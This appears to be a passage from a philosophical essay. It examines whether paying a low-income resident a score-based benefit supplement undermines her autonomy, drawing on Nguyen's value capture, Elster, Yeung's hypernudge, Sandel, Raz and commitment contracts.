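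The first condition suggests an inexpensive remedy. Mara needs €200 to cover essentials, which takes 40 points. The council could pay her €200 whatever she scored, plus €5 for each point above 40. She would still get €300 for a score of 60 and gain €5 from each further point, but a bad month would no longer put her home at risk. Making the supplement smaller would be a mistake. In an example from Millum and Garnett, an ethics committee orders researchers to cut a $100 payment to people living on less than a dollar a day, which would reduce the temptation but leave them poorer.

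The best reply to the argument from pressure is that an extra option can't make someone less free. *Payment in challenge studies* makes this point about medical research, where payment leaves participants better off in one way and they can still decline. This reply is convincing when Mara has a secure €1,500. She might find the supplement tempting, but as Millum and Garnett point out, nobody forces a person on an acceptable salary to take a better-paid job. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* describes another worry, that very attractive payments impair people's judgement of risks. An extra €300 seems unlikely to impair the judgement of someone who can already pay her bills.

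The reply depends on Mara's other income staying secure. If the council might cut her basic benefits because most residents earn the supplement, she has a reason to keep her score up now. And if landlords raise rents by €100 because the supplement gives most tenants more money, refusing it leaves her worse off than before the scheme.

The argument therefore counts mainly against the version in which Mara has €700 and the council chooses her goals. It is strongest if the council created her need for the supplement by taking away an earlier benefit.

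### When the score replaces Mara's own values

A score can change what people care about even when no money is involved. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the daily goals on their Fitbits. Value capture, as he defines it, has three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
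2. Something in their surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of those values.
3. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Mara may value friendship in ways she would struggle to put into words. Suppose the score counts how many friends she sees each week. After a year, she might turn down a long walk with a friend who is going through a divorce because three quick coffees earn more points. She might not notice the change, since she would still say that friendship matters to her. Nguyen calls this "application capture", in which a measure comes to determine how a person applies a value without changing how they describe it.

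Nguyen thinks this is harmful because people live better when they adjust their values to fit their own lives. They try out a goal, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or miserable, and change it if necessary. He was unhappy as a rock climber while he chased harder grades, and happier once he aimed to climb gracefully. Mara can't adjust an official score this way. A large institution needs measures that many people can apply consistently and that it can add up, so its measures leave out much of what makes a value fit a particular person. Her consent would not solve this. Nguyen compares such consent to accepting a software licence, where the only choice is to accept or reject all of it.

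The argument so far is that captured values serve people badly, not that they reduce autonomy. Nguyen considers an argument about autonomy but says he is undecided about it. An earlier version of his paper relied on such an argument, but he dropped it in response to philosophers, especially feminists, who stress how much the values of even autonomous people depend on others.

If autonomy means living by values one can endorse on reflection, it is easier to see how the payments could reduce it. Mara has lost some autonomy if she would reject the score's priorities on reflection, or if having the score has made her stop thinking about them. But she may have considered those priorities and agreed with them, in which case learning them from the council has not made her less autonomous.

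An AI interviewer could tailor the measure to Mara, but her payments would then be hard to compare with other residents', which would push the council back towards a standard score.

Nguyen accepts that people can use scores as tools and drop them when they stop helping. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether they feel healthier and happier, has not lost control of their values. A score can also help people discover new values. In *What’s Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen says that climbing's grading system made him pay closer attention to how he moved, which led to a joy he would not otherwise have found.

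His experience with philosophy rankings shows how long it can take to stop pursuing a score. He entered the field to think about questions such as the meaning of life, but spent years writing narrow technical articles for highly ranked journals. According to 99% Invisible, a podcast about design, he gave up on the rankings and followed his curiosity only after ten years in which he nearly left the profession.

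Nguyen attributes much of the difference between games and institutional scores to choice. According to Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), a report of a talk about the book, people choose to play games and can step back to ask whether they were worthwhile. In an interview with Johnson for the audiobook company Audible, he said players can also change a game's scoring to suit themselves. Mara is in a similar position if she chooses her goals and can change them. If the council chooses them, each month she tries ignoring the score could cost her hundreds of euros.

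Needing the money might protect Mara from value capture. Nguyen contrasts law school administrators, who had to chase a magazine's rankings, with students who came to care about the rankings for their own sake. With an income of €700, Mara might treat the score as a tedious job and make fun of it with her friends, while with €1,500 she might enjoy watching the number rise and gradually make that her goal. This is speculative, but a comfortable income clearly doesn't protect people completely. Governments came to care a lot about their rank in the United Nations' Human Development Index, even though a higher rank brought no reward.

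Letting Mara see the rule could help her criticise its priorities, but it could also do harm if she plans her week around them. Nguyen thinks people find scores attractive partly because scores are clear and make choices easy to justify to others.

The value capture argument counts against schemes in which the council chooses the goals, regardless of Mara's income. Nguyen's evidence is mainly case studies, which give good reason to believe that value capture happens but little indication of how likely it is to happen to Mara.

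### Friendship at €5 a point

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are "essentially by-products", meaning that people can reach them only while aiming at something else. For example, trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, and nobody can become spontaneous by following an instruction to be spontaneous. Friendship and generosity are similar in that they depend partly on why a person acts, which leads to the third argument:

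1. The score rewards friendship, courage and generosity.
2. These goods require certain motives. For instance, a friend visits you because she cares about you.
3. The supplement gives Mara a financial motive for the same behaviour.
4. If she acts from that motive, the council pays for something that looks like the good but lacks an essential part of it.

Payment affects Mara's autonomy if she wants to be generous for other people's sake. When she helps a neighbour in order to earn points, she acts on a reason that she would not endorse. This argument differs from the worry about crowding out, which is that people lose their original motivation. Mara might visit her friends as often as before but now do it for the wrong reason.

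The argument does not apply to everything in the score. A brisk walk is equally good for Mara's heart whether she takes it for her health or for €5. She can also accept the money without making it her reason for acting, just as a nurse can care about her patients and still expect a salary. If Mara would have phoned her friend without the supplement, the friendship is probably intact, although her friend may doubt it.

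One possible reply draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which argues that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. It also holds that fully virtuous people choose such acts for their own sake, so a beginner is still only practising. Mara's paid generosity might be such practice. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a similar example, in which an adult gives a child sweets for playing chess and more sweets for winning. At first the child has every reason to cheat. Later, the child may come to love the game itself, and cheating would then undermine the child's own reason for playing.

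The sweets are useful because the child can eventually do without them. Mara, however, would keep earning €5 a point for as long as the scheme lasted. A council persuaded by Aristotle could pay her by score for a year and then fix her supplement at €300 whatever she did. It would find out whether she had formed a habit, and she would have a chance to be generous without being paid for it. But evidence from other schemes gives only weak grounds for expecting payment to create a lasting love of the activity.

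Elster discusses a related plan by the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave like believers until belief came. Elster points out that they would also have to forget that their belief began this way, or they would have reason to doubt it. Mara would find forgetting difficult because she would see the payments on her bank statement every month.

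The argument from motives counts against paying Mara for friendship, courage or generosity when she can see the rule, whatever her income and even if she chose these goals herself. Unfortunately, it also gives the council a reason to hide the rule, because Mara could not phone a friend for the money if she did not know that doing so raised her income.

### A system that learns what moves Mara

Suppose the council does hide the rule and lets the system adapt its offers to Mara. On weekday mornings, she ignores messages offering her points to join a choir. At ten on Sunday evenings, when she is often lonely, she usually accepts. The system can exploit her loneliness without detecting it, just by recording which messages work and sending more like them.

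In "'Hypernudge': Big Data as a mode of regulation by design" (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung examines this kind of influence. A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, changes how people see their options without forbidding any or making them much more expensive. A hypernudge uses data about people to keep adjusting what each of them sees. Mara's supplement adds money, so it is more than a nudge, but the timing and wording of each offer could influence her in the same way.

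The argument is that the system chooses messages by their effect on what Mara does, regardless of whether they give her a good reason to act. Some messages will therefore work by bypassing her judgement. If she makes enough of her decisions this way, she no longer governs her life by reasons she can endorse, even if each decision is harmless.

An offer on Sunday evening might succeed because Mara has time to think, or because she is too tired to think, and a system that maximised acceptances would treat the two cases alike. Some effective messages could also be cruel. Kiener describes researchers in El Paso who fitted mirrors inside supermarket trolleys to make shoppers more aware of their weight while buying food. He cites the philosopher Caloia, who argues that the resulting shame can be so severe for obese people that the mirrors may become coercive. If shame worked on Mara, the system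 could use it in private messages that nobody else would see or object to.

Disclosure and consent might solve the problem. In each message, the system could tell Mara that it chose Sunday evening because she often accepts offers then, and include a button to stop such messages. She might welcome this, just as she might ask a friend to nag her about the choir. This would be the kind of consented guidance Laukkonen and colleagues favour, though they also think people should be able to choose a system that simply follows instructions.

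Yeung argues that notice and consent are not enough. When Mara signs up, neither she nor the council knows what the system will learn about her, so she can't agree to it in any detail. Explaining each message when it arrives would help but would not make every message acceptable. The mirrors in El Paso were in plain sight and could still shame people. A better test is whether Mara would still want a message after learning why it works on her. She might keep the Sunday reminders and reject anything that relied on shame. She would also need a way to stop the messages without losing money, especially if she had only €700.

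This argument counts against any version that secretly learns what motivates Mara, even if she chose the goals and has plenty of money. It is much weaker if the system explains itself and she can easily turn the personalisation off, and it does not apply to a fixed, public rule.

### Grant's and Sandel's tests

The political theorist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power in *Strings Attached* (2012). She asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and how it affects the character of those involved. The political philosopher Michael Sandel raises two objections to markets in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). They can be unfair, when poverty or inequality keeps people from agreeing freely, and they can be corrupting, when paying for something degrades it.

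An income of €1,500 would largely answer Grant's question about voluntariness and Sandel's objection about unfairness. Corruption would remain a problem, because a higher income does not make it better to befriend someone for points. Sandel also criticises payments for losing weight or giving up smoking, arguing that they replace people's concern for their own health with an external reason. That seems too strict, because it is hard to see what valuable attitude to dentistry Mara loses if a payment gets her to the dentist.

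The council's purpose, which Grant asks about, could be a problem in any version of the scheme. If the council wanted higher scores mainly to improve its national ranking or justify cutting mental health services, it would be using Mara even if she liked her goals and could see the rule. Grant's question about character can also apply to officials, who may lose the habit of persuading residents or listening to their reasons for refusing if they can raise a score by adjusting payments.

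### Whether a council may promote good lives

Some liberals would reject even the best version of Mara's scheme, because they think governments should stay neutral about what makes a life good. *Perfectionists* think governments may promote valuable ways of living. Joseph Raz, one of the most influential, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options and that governments can help provide them without coercing anyone. His examples include honours for artists and grants for people who start community centres.

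Raz's argument is the strongest case for the supplement, since Mara is not really free to join a choir if she can't afford an evening off work. But it supports funding the choir more clearly than scoring Mara. A subsidised choir gives her another option and lets her decide how much singing matters to her, while a supplement that depends on her total score puts a price on nearly everything she does.

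Jonathan Quong, who defends neutrality in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objects to such subsidies too. He thinks they express a negative judgement about people's ability to run their own lives, since the government could give them the money to spend as they choose. This objection is weaker for the choir, because a choir needs a hall and enough singers, and residents acting separately might struggle to organise one. It is much stronger for the supplement, because the council already sends Mara cash every month and could stop attaching conditions to it.

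### Staking one's own money

Mara could also use money to change her behaviour without the council setting her goals or judging her behaviour. In a *commitment contract*, people put up their own money and lose it if they miss a goal they set for themselves. Mara might stake €50 on going to choir practice four times in a month. An app that returned Ines's own €50 as she made her visits would also be a commitment contract.

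The contract would still put pressure on her, and on a wet Thursday she might resent the decision she made three weeks earlier. But if she still thinks the choir is good for her and just wants to stay on the sofa, the contract helps her act on her own judgement. The case is harder if she has discovered that she hates singing, because the contract holds her to a value she no longer has. Short contracts limit this problem.

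Few people seem to want such contracts. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers about $800 to quit. Others could receive a similar total, but $150 of it was their own deposit, which they would lose if they failed. Ninety percent of those offered the reward accepted, compared with 14 percent of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7 percent of everyone offered the reward had quit, compared with 10.2 percent of everyone offered the deposit. But among people who would have accepted either offer, the deposit was more effective.

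A council that cared only about results would therefore choose the reward. Commitment contracts also suit people with savings, and Mara could not spare €50 if she had only €700 a month. The council could avoid this problem by giving her the €300 unconditionally and letting her stake some of it if she wished. She would probably change her behaviour less than under the scored supplement, but she would have chosen any change she made.

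### Feeling free and being free

The council might try to settle the question by asking Mara how free she feels. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, use "autonomy" to mean the experience of acting willingly. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires that ask, for example, how free people feel to decide how to live. If Mara went to yoga only to pay the rent, her answers would probably reflect some of the pressure she was under.

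Mara's ratings would reveal much less about value capture or hidden steering. Nguyen points out that people whose values a metric has captured can be wholehearted and energetic. Mara might love chasing points and feel completely free. She would also have no reason to resent the Sunday messages if she did not know how the system chose them. A commitment contract, by contrast, might make her feel controlled even though she was carrying out her own plan. Her ratings would be even less reliable if they counted towards her flourishing score.

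The council could collect better evidence about Mara's autonomy, although no questionnaire can directly measure autonomy in the philosophical sense. It could fix her supplement at €300 for three months, show her the scoring rule and the messages that had influenced her, and then ask which of her goals she wanted to keep. If she dropped most of them, her earlier high ratings would be poor evidence that she had been living by her own values.
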